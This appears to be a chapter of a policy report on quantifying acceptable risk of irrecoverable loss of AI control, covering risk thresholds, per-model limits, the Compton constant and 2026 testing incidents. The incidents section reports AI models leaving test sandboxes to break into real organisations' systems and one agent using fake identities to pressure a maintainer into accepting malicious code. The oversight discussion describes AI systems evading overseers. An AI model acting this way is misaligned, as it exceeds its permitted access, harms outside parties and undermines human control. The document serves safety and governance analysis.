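|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 19% |
| People live their present 40 years | 0.03 | 19% |
| Half as good as after a successful launch | 0.5 | 37% |
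| As far below death as success is above it | −1 | 9% |

In this model, treating disempowerment as equivalent to extinction is therefore almost right when people survive but miss out on the benefits of AI. It is too strict if a misaligned AI would still provide those benefits, and too lenient if people would suffer under that AI. Someone who values human control for its own sake would choose a lower w, even if life without that control were long and comfortable.

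### Distance from the regulators' limits

Applied to an event that kills everyone, the American nuclear safety goal would permit a risk of 5 in 10 million per year for the whole world. One way to compare a single gamble with a yearly limit is to ask how long the yearly limit would take to permit as much risk:

| Premises | Largest acceptable one-off risk | Time to permit as much under the nuclear goal |
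|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: living people only, now or never | 97% | 7 million years |
| Bostrom: living people only, waiting allowed | 19% | 410,000 years |
| Jones: faster growth only, γ = 2, now or never | 4.9% | 100,000 years |
| Survival model: background risk of 0.1% per year | 0.9% | 19,000 years |
| Survival model: background risk of 1 in 100 million per year | 1 in 10 million | 10 weeks |

The last row uses a background risk equal to Russell's limit, which he chose partly by comparison with asteroids. If natural disasters were the only other threat to humanity, a limit calculated from benefits would be about as strict as safety regulation. Most of the difference between the two approaches therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence, and on whether ordinary deaths count as part of that danger.

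The rest of the difference comes from AI's expected effect on the background risk. Nuclear regulators allow a plant to add 0.1% to everyday risk, and they don't raise that limit even if its electricity might prevent deaths elsewhere. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% per year, the same rule would allow AI to add a risk of one in a million per year. The survival model starts from the same background risk but permits a one-time deployment risk of 0.9%, because it assumes that a successful launch would permanently end the background risk. If AI removed none of that risk, the model would permit no deployment risk.

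## Annual risk thresholds for AI developers: the GovAI and SaferAI proposals

If people agreed on a worldwide limit of one in a million per year for irrecoverable loss of control, somebody would still have to work out how much of that risk each AI developer may run. Two research groups have proposed ways to write yearly limits for developers: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper on risk thresholds, and SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Neither group proposes a number for loss of control.

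### Scope

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets the number must first decide which scenarios count, over what period, where the harm may occur, and how directly the AI system must have caused it.

All else equal, a limit with a narrower scope should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in a million per year for all routes to loss of control combined, then sets separate limits for escape during training, escape during a company's internal use, escape after release, and theft of the model. If the four limits are equal, each has to be 1 in 4 million per year.

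Shorter periods also need stricter limits, since 1 in a million per year is about 1 in 12 million per month. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which may fit the yearly business cycle. Short periods are easier to assess, but they miss slow harms, such as a biological weapons project that takes several years. Loss of control could be slow too. If only a tenth of a model's lifetime risk falls in the 12 months after its release, a limit of 1 in 10 million for those months permits 1 in a million overall. A regulator could cover the later risk by repeating the assessment every year as long as any copy of the model exists.

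The limit may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies serve customers everywhere and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer. National borders matter most when a limit concerns expected deaths. An American regulator that counted only American deaths would leave out about 96% of the deaths from an event that killed everyone. A limit on the probability of the event avoids this problem.

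Koessler and colleagues start with the "but-for" test from law, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They add that a threshold could be limited to direct harms. Such a threshold would include an attack by criminals using a model, but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. It would probably also exclude people gradually ceding control by depending on AI, which some definitions of loss of control include.

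The but-for test can give the wrong count when several dangerous systems are involved at once. If systems from two developers escape in the same week and either would have been enough to end human control, neither passes the test, because the other would still have ended it. The event then counts against neither developer. If the two systems could succeed only by working together, both would pass and the event would count twice, which is clearly the safer error.

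### Total and marginal risk

For harms that existed before AI, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to a baseline. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Their example of a risk that AI creates is rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control and cause harm on their own. This risk has no baseline to subtract, so the threshold should apply to the total.

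Marginal risk is simple enough to work out for the first dangerous system, but once several developers have one, each can treat the others as its baseline. Suppose ten developers each run a 1-in-1,000 risk of irrecoverable loss of control per year, and each argues that its customers would move to equally dangerous rivals if it withdrew. By that reasoning, every developer's marginal risk is zero, even though the total risk is about 1% per year. Koessler and colleagues recognize the danger that each company will behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

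Some companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI review, quotes Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Under that policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026. Google DeepMind's policy also lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on deployment.

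Baselines can also drift. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers compare their models with human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model is allowed to add at most 1 in 10 million per year to the risk of the last. After 50 models, the newest could carry a risk of 1 in 200,000 per year, although every release met its limit. European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, under which a new system may add no risk beyond the state of the art. That would stop risk from rising from one model to the next, but the total could still grow as companies ran more models.

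### Choosing the number and using it

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. This works fairly well for the risk to one person, where many regulators use one in a million per year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequencies that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so an AI regulator who wanted to copy one would have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

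Part of the spread comes from how much stricter regulators are about large accidents than small ones. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 people only once in a billion years, so a hundred times as many deaths requires a frequency 10,000 times lower. Extended to eight billion deaths, this rule gives a limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion per year. Nobody could show that any activity met that limit, and the rule was hardly meant to cover extinction. Anyone who copies a rule from an industry with much smaller accidents has to decide how far to extend it.

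Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. Estimates are unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A developer could also compare its risk estimate directly with the risk threshold. If the estimate were too high, the developer might have to carry out more tests or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. American nuclear regulators similarly declined to make their accident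 frequencies a licensing requirement.

A company has a reason to produce a low risk estimate even if the limit is set in advance, as Kent proposed for physics experiments. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having separate assessors estimate each step of a scenario. For loss of control, one group could estimate how often a system would try to escape, another how often it would succeed, and a third how often recovery would then fail.

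The third group would have to picture a system that can escape. Such a system is probably also better than average at resisting recovery, so an estimate for an ordinary system would be too low. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about cyberattacks in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*: an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent.

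Thresholds that only inform decisions are a weak protection against an irreversible event. A company could estimate a 1% yearly risk of permanently losing control, notify its board and carry on. A middle course would be to let an estimate far above the limit stop a project, but not to treat an estimate below it as enough for approval.

### SaferAI's risk tolerance

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) begin with a risk tolerance, the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process, and that until regulators do, developers should publish their own after consulting the public.

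The preferred form is probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum chance of a given amount of economic damage in a year. If severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a scenario and assign it a probability. In an example from Campos and colleagues, the chance that a large language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% a year.

The example illustrates the format and is not a proposed limit for loss of control. At 10% per year, the chance of at least one event in a decade would be 65%. The format suits irrecoverable loss of control quite well, because that event either happens or doesn't, and nobody has to put a price on it. But the example doesn't specify the exposure unit, so the 10% could apply to one model, to all of one company's models or to every model in the world. If ten companies each used up a 10% allowance independently,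 the chance of at least one event would be 65% in a single year.

The framework also shows how easily a borrowed limit can be quoted without its scope. Campos and colleagues convert aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. But that limit applies separately to each of up to 100 kinds of failure, so the figure for the whole aircraft is one event per 1,142 plane-years.

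An engineer deciding whether to continue a training run today can do little with a yearly probability, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, measures danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around safeguards, measures how well those safeguards work. In a fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year.

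The tolerance, the danger and the required control depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Take a developer with a tolerance of 1 in 10 million per year for irrecoverable loss of control. Suppose that its systems would make one serious escape attempt per year, and that people could not recover from one successful escape in 100. The controls may then fail in at most 1 in 100,000 attempts:

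1 attempt per year × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year

If the next model tried to escape ten times as often, the controls could fail in at most 1 in a million attempts. If the developer could show only that the controls fail in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts, its systems would have to try to escape less than once per century.

When controls fall short, the framework requires the developer to stop until the controls improve. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer mainly has to limit what its models can do. In early 2025, they knew of no process that could provide strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities would not cause harm. They also want monitoring during training, because a system could escape before release.

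They describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that wants to concentrate on coding, for example, might reserve more of its budget for the risk of cyberattacks. Dividing the budget is harder for loss of control, which might require skill at both hacking and long-term planning. If neither skill is dangerous without the other, there is no correct way to divide the risk between them.

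### How companies scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its policy never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in between. For risk tolerance, 80% of the score depends on how the company defines it and 20% on how the company chose it, for instance by consulting the public. The definition score is the average of three criteria, shown here with the overall result:

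| Company | Described in words | With a probability attached | Severity and probability both in numbers | Overall score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

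Even the 10% scores for probability are generous. Meta received its 10% for expressing hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum probability for it. None of the 12 companies had a frequency target for any kind of harm, so Meta's 22% does not measure progress toward one.

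The policies gave especially little detail on loss of control. For misuse, xAI specified a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind had thresholds for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, but called them exploratory and declined to set criteria for acceptable risk.

These scores measure what companies have published, and a company's practice could be better or worse. SaferAI also grades companies against its own framework, and it helped G42 write its policy. Other graders might well disagree about whether a policy deserves 25% or 50%. The column of zeros depends much less on judgement, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

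Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of criteria for acceptable risk, and these thresholds show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Developers also have no agreed way to combine separate risks into a verdict on a whole system, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk is enough to reject it. Established risk management sometimes allows a new risk if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much. I think it is right to reject such trades for irrecoverable loss of control, because less fraud or fewer cyberattacks would do little to make up for losing all ability to correct AI.

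Even with better policies, developers would need risk estimates to compare with the limit. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warn that many risk models may give only a lower bound because they cover a selection of scenarios. Setting a threshold requires an upper bound. Suppose the scenarios in a risk model add up to 1 in 10 million per year but make up only a fifth of the true risk. A developer with a limit of 1 in 10 million would then appear to comply, although its true risk was 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. For loss of control, nobody knows what fraction of the risk the scenarios cover, since there are no past cases to compare them with.

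Nobody can test the estimates against outcomes without waiting for the catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several risk models built on different assumptions. If one safeguard ranks above another in every model, a developer could use that ranking to decide which to add first, even when the models' estimates of total risk differ widely. The ranking could not show that the developer had met a yearly limit. Some researchers also use language models in place of scarce human experts. This is a weakness when the risk is loss of control, because a system that people might lose control of could be helping to estimate that risk.

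### Dividing a world limit among developers

Suppose the world limit is 1 in a million per year and there are ten developers. One has 40% of the industry's revenue, another has 20%, and the other eight have 5% each. The revenue leader and two others have the most capable systems. Assume that a split by capability divides 90% of the permitted risk equally among these three and leaves the remaining 10% to the other seven.

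An eleventh developer then arrives with one of the most capable systems and takes a tenth of the industry's revenue, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. To keep the world limit, the regulator has to recalculate every allowance:

| Rule for dividing the limit | Revenue leader | Less capable developer with 5% of revenue | Revenue leader after the eleventh enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11 million |
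| By revenue | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2.8 million |
| By capability | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 4.4 million |

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but companies could exploit them. A company could double its allowance by splitting into two, while two companies that merged would lose one of their allowances. Equal shares also give a developer of simple chatbots the same allowance as the developer of the world's most capable system, even though the chatbot developer hardly needs it.

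Revenue is a rough measure of how much people value a company's products. Maritime regulators used it in a similar way to work out how much benefit should justify a given risk of death. Koessler and colleagues object that much of AI's benefit, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. Dividing the risk allowance by revenue would also exclude new companies, because a company with no sales would have no allowance and so could not release a product to earn revenue.

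Giving larger risk allowances to developers with more capable systems matches the allowances to where the risk is, but it rewards companies for building more dangerous systems. Giving these developers smaller allowances would discourage that. However, most of the total allowance would then go to developers who don't need it, and the leading developers might be unable to comply at all.

Whichever rule the regulator chooses, established developers have to become safer each time a competitor enters, even if their own systems haven't changed. They would presumably object. If the regulator instead let them keep 1 in 10 million each and gave newcomers the same, the total would rise to 1.1 in a million with 11 developers and 1 in 100,000 with 100. The shared budget for missions to Mars similarly depended on a forecast of the number of spacecraft.

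For a fixed list of developers, the limits add up to a ceiling on their combined risk, because the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the developers' systems share flaws. But the ceiling covers only the developers on the list and the scenarios that count against them. If ten developers complied but an eleventh ignored the rules and ran a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the world's total risk would be about 1,000 times the ceiling.

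Some scenarios may not be attributable to any single developer. Systems from different companies might cause a loss of control by interacting, and someone might steal a model or modify a published one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that when companies adapt and reuse one another's AI systems, it becomes hard to distinguish developers from users. A regulator would need to specify whether an altered copy counts toward the allowance of the original developer or of the company that altered it, since otherwise both could leave it out.

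A regulator could also hold some of the limit in reserve. If it kept back 20%, each of the ten developers would get 1 in 12.5 million per year instead of 1 in 10 million. The regulator could then give two newcomers the same allowance without reducing the others', and 1 in 25 million would remain for scenarios that can't be attributed to a single developer. If a third newcomer arrived, the regulator would have to divide the limit again.

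## Counting per model: the Compton constant

A developer with a yearly risk allowance still has to decide whether to go ahead with each model. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses human intelligence in every respect, before they decide whether to release it. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he says it is not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". Tegmark, who estimates the probability at 90%, calls it the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly estimated the odds of the first atomic bomb test destroying the world.

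### A probability without a limit

Tegmark and three of his students introduced the term "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and also describes it more narrowly as the chance that one instance of "nested scalable oversight" fails. In this method, people use an AI system they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still, until they reach the system they want. Every step has to succeed, so with three steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the Compton constant would be about 3%.

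Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates that Engels and colleagues estimated for three of four simplified games between AI overseers and more capable AI systems trying to evade them. Engels and colleagues leave realistic estimates of the constant to future work, and the expert opinions they cite range from negligible (Yann LeCun) to high enough that losing control would be the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton). The Guardian also describes the 90% differently from the paper, as the chance that highly advanced AI would "pose an existential threat". That is not quite the chance that a system escapes, since people might recapture one that did.

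Neither the paper by Engels and colleagues nor Tegmark's interview gives a maximum acceptable value for the constant, although the paper begins with limits from other industries, per flight-hour for aircraft and per year for reactors. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on a value, their agreement would create the "political will" for global safety rules. The missing limit hardly matters at 90%, a risk very few people would accept, but it would matter if a company calculated 1 in 10,000 and its board had to decide whether that was low enough.

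### Compton's odds

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the fusion might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took a train from California to discuss this with Compton, then his superior. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton recalled in his memoirs that the two men wanted further experiments to confirm that this could not happen.

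Compton's reported limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had spoken to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her wording, "approximately three in one million", and Nautilus reports the same threshold.

Other accounts give different numbers. The Guardian gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. Its sentence is almost identical to one in John Horgan's older article *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, so the two are probably not independent. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 in 100,000, ten times higher than Buck's figure. Three in a million has the best support, because it appears in Buck's own words and the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated it in 1975. Buck presents it as a limit that Compton had set, whereas Horgan and The Guardian present their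 figure as the result of Compton's calculation.

None of the physicists' known calculations produced a probability. Hans Bethe worked on the problem in 1942, and Emil Konopinski later studied it in more detail. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin summarised the argument in a secret report. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. Their "safety factor" is the ratio of losses to gains. Turning that ratio into odds of three in a million would require a further judgement about how likely the analysis was to be wrong.

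Compton may not have known the details. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's much better ones. When Dudley revived Buck's figure, Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Time reported that he had earlier told a Senate committee, more cautiously, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

Before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so some caution was reasonable. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe. He points to a later mistake at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, where scientists expected the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. It yielded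 three times as much, because a form of lithium they had assumed would contribute nothing released more energy than the main fuel. If the Trinity analysis had a 1% chance of containing an error that serious, and such an error meant a 1-in-1,000 chance of ignition, the risk would have been at least 1 in 100,000, three times Compton's limit.

Tegmark's proposal borrows the number from this story, but the physicists' main achievement was their argument for why the reaction would die out. In an early article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe agreed that scientists must examine such dangers "in great detail" before a test, and wrote that existing nuclear theory made this possible. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape control. Ord suggests that the bomb project could have had one team argue against proceeding and another repeat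 the analysis independently. Having several companies calculate the Compton constant would be a similar but weaker check, because all of them would profit from a low answer.

### Thirty models a year

Suppose regulators set the missing limit at one in a million per model, a third of Compton's figure, and a company releases four models every seven weeks, or about 30 a year. If each model's risk is exactly at the limit and failures are independent, the company's total risk is about 3 in 100,000 per year.

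That is 3,000 times the limit that Stuart Russell proposed for the whole world, even though every model meets the per-model limit. Ten companies releasing models at the same pace would bring the total to 3 in 10,000 per year. To keep their combined risk within a world limit of 1 in a million per year, each model would have to stay below about 1 in 300 million.

For a permanent failure with probability p at regular intervals of length τ, Engels and colleagues write the chance that people are still in control after a time t as:

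P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

They call the time at which this probability falls to one half the "control half life". For a company releasing 30 models a year, τ is about 12 days:

| Chance of losing control per model | Chance per year | Control half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 23,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 230 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 23 years |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 2.3 years |
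| 1 in 10 | 96% | 80 days |

At Tegmark's 90%, people would probably lose control with the first release.

Releasing half as many models doubles the half-life if the risk per model stays the same, but that risk might rise. A company that released one model a year instead of 30 would presumably make a much larger jump in ability each time, with less experience of the steps in between. The risk from that one model could exceed the combined risk from the 30 smaller steps.

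### Models with the same flaws

Adding up the risks overstates the total when models share flaws, as copies of one model do. The atomic bomb is an extreme case, because whether a given design ignites the atmosphere depends on the laws of physics, which do not change between tests. If the three-in-a-million risk came entirely from uncertainty about those laws, 1,000 identical tests would carry a total risk of three in a million, because the first test would show whether the design ignites the atmosphere. Adding up the risks as if the tests were independent would give three in a thousand.

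AI models from one company probably lie somewhere between identical bombs and independent risks. They may share training data and methods, and some may start from the same trained parameters, or weights. Suppose a fraction s of each model's risk comes from a single flaw that would make all n models fail, while the rest is independent. For small risks, the total is then:

total risk ≈ p × (s + n × (1 − s))

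With 30 models at one in a million each:

| Share of risk from the common flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 30 in a million |
| 50% | 15.5 in a million |
| 90% | 3.9 in a million |
| All | 1 in a million |

Nobody knows the right share, and a company that wants to release more models has a reason to claim a high one. A regulator could avoid the argument by treating the full sum as a ceiling, which is safe if each model's figure is correct.

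However, a company would probably calculate all its figures by the same method, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. If there is a 1% chance that the method is flawed and that each model's true risk is 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the yearly risk from the company's 30 models is about 3 in 10,000, eleven times what it reported. Comparing the 30 estimates with one another would not reveal the problem. Nested oversight could also spread errors, since a system with a hidden flaw may oversee its successors. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better.

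If models share a flaw, it might show up early, so each safe release makes the next one look safer. This evidence is limited, because new models are usually more capable than old ones, and a flaw might do no harm until a model is capable enough to escape or until somebody gives it the opportunity. The bomb makers had a similar problem. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear of igniting the atmosphere lasted throughout the weapons test programme, because bombs grew from 20 kilotons at Trinity to 20 megatons and the estimated safety margin shrank. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion reactions directly and found them less likely than Teller's team had assumed. An AI developer would likewise need new evidence for each large increase in ability.

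### What counts as one model

Any limit per model also needs a rule for counting models. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose. This can be as harmless as teaching it a company's house style, but it can also remove safeguards and add dangerous skills. If every fine-tuned version counts as part of the original, the developer could change the risk substantially without recalculating it. Counting each version as a new model would give a developer with 1,000 customised versions 1,000 allowances, which total 1 in 1,000 if the limit per model is 1 in a million.

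If all copies of a model with open weights, which anyone can download, count as one model, the developer's estimate has to cover everything users might do, including fine-tuning. With 10,000 copies and independent failures, the average risk per copy would have to be 1 in 10 billion to keep the total at one in a million. If the one-in-a-million limit applied to each copy separately, the total risk could reach 1%.

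Tegmark asks for a calculation before release, which would come too late for a system that escaped during training or internal testing. Physicists examined the danger of the Trinity test before it took place, so the equivalent for AI would be a calculation before training or first use. This would also cover models that are never released. If a company trained ten models for every one it released, counting only the released models could understate its risk by a factor of ten.

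Take a developer that trains one model, releases it along with 20 fine-tuned versions, and keeps nine other models for internal use. It also publishes the weights of the first model, and other people make 10,000 copies. With a limit of one in a million per model, the permitted total depends on the counting rule:

| What counts as a model | Number | Permitted total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The original release, including its versions and copies | 1 | 1 in a million |
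| Every released version | 21 | 21 in a million |
| Every version, released or internal | 30 | 30 in a million |
| Every version and every copy | 10,030 | 1% |

The systems are the same in every row, but the permitted risk varies by a factor of 10,000.

A developer could meet a per-model limit without reducing the total risk by splitting one system into several models. Suppose a general-purpose system has a risk of 4 in a million, four times the limit. The developer could replace it with four specialised models, for coding, research, conversation and running other software, and send each request to the appropriate one. If each model carried a quarter of the original risk, all four would meet the limit, but the total would still be 4 in a million. Splitting might even increase the risk if the four models could do things together that no single assessment had considered.

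Merging models has a different advantage. A developer that described 30 successive models as updates to one product would have only one allowance, but it might have to do the calculation only once, before the first and weakest version. The official figure would stay at one in a million however dangerous the later versions became.

A regulator could remove the benefit of splitting by capping the developer's total risk for the year, including risk from internal models. The four specialised models would then use as much of the allowance as the system they replaced. To prevent merging from hiding new risks, the regulator would also have to require a new calculation whenever further training, new tools or wider access could change the risk, whatever the developer called the result.

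## Counting per deployment-year: the incidents of 2026

The deployment-year is the closest match to the reactor-year among the units proposed for AI. Between July and October 2026, AI developers and a British government institute disclosed a series of incidents that a regulator might try to use to calculate a rate per deployment-year.

### One year, counted three ways

A deployment-year can mean a year of service for one model or a year of running time for one copy of it. A regulator could also use a smaller unit, such as an hour of work by an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Take a widely used model with an average of 100,000 copies running at any moment, a tenth of them as agents. After a year in service, the counts are:

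| Unit | Number in one year | Expected events at 1 in 100,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One model in service for a year | 1 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| One running copy for a year | 100,000 | 1 a year |
| One hour of agent work | 87.6 million | 876 a year |

To keep the model as a whole at 1 in 100,000 per year, the limit would have to be 1 in 10 billion per copy-year, or about 1 in 9 trillion per agent-hour.

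Copy-years also vary more than reactor-years. A reactor runs more or less continuously, whereas a copy-year could consist of 105,000 separate five-minute conversations or 365 day-long agent tasks. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If trouble tends to arise late in long tasks, a developer could accumulate many copy-years of short conversations without learning much about agents. Counting agent-hours would exclude those conversations, although an hour early in a task may still be safer than an hour near the end.

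### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

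Anthropic found these three incidents within a day of starting to look, on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious.

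The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, discovered its incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, during a hacking exercise that deliberately gave them internet access. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour. AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

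Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, again after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It was still investigating and promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model that had happened in May. In late July, Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had told the AI developers involved (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

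Finally, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of misbehaviour on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

People could still stop the AI systems in all these cases, so none was an irrecoverable loss of control. But if break-ins take two or three months to discover, the latest two or three months of any apparently clean record may include break-ins that nobody has found yet. Nuclear operators would almost certainly notice a damaged core sooner than that.

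### From counts to rates

Four known cases at Meta and Google, without a total number of runs, give no rate. AISI and Anthropic did publish totals:

| Record | Runs with an incident | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 3% |
| AISI: five other models | 0 | 44 runs | 0% |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
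| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 2,900, mostly because Anthropic added transcripts from activities unrelated to hacking. Four of its runs attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so counting incidents instead of runs would roughly halve both rates. A rate for this kind of failure would need the number of runs that had both an open internet connection and a reason to use it, which neither total provides.

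The most usable figure is that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 35%.

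The figure is also a rate per run, measured under conditions chosen to bring out a model's hacking ability. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible unless the model went beyond the task's intended scope. If each run had lasted a day, nine incidents in 43 days would amount to 76 per copy-year. That rate is unlikely to apply to a copy that answers customers' questions about their phone bills, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

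Adding up cases from different companies is also a problem because one supplier's mistake could appear in several companies' records, much as one earthquake damaged three reactors at Fukushima. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini break-ins had also led to incidents with other developers' models.

### What a clean record shows

Since irrecoverable loss of control has never happened, the only direct evidence about its frequency is a record with no events. The reasoning that requires 300,000 clean deployment-years to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 works for a record of any length. After n independent units without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is, for all but the smallest records, very close to:

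upper bound = 3/n

The bound is the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, and the true rate could be far lower.

Eight developers operating for five years make 40 developer-years. With no irrecoverable loss of control, the bound is 7.5% per developer-year. If each developer's risk equaled this bound, the chance that at least one would irrecoverably lose control in the next year would be about 45%, so a clean record of this length offers little reassurance.

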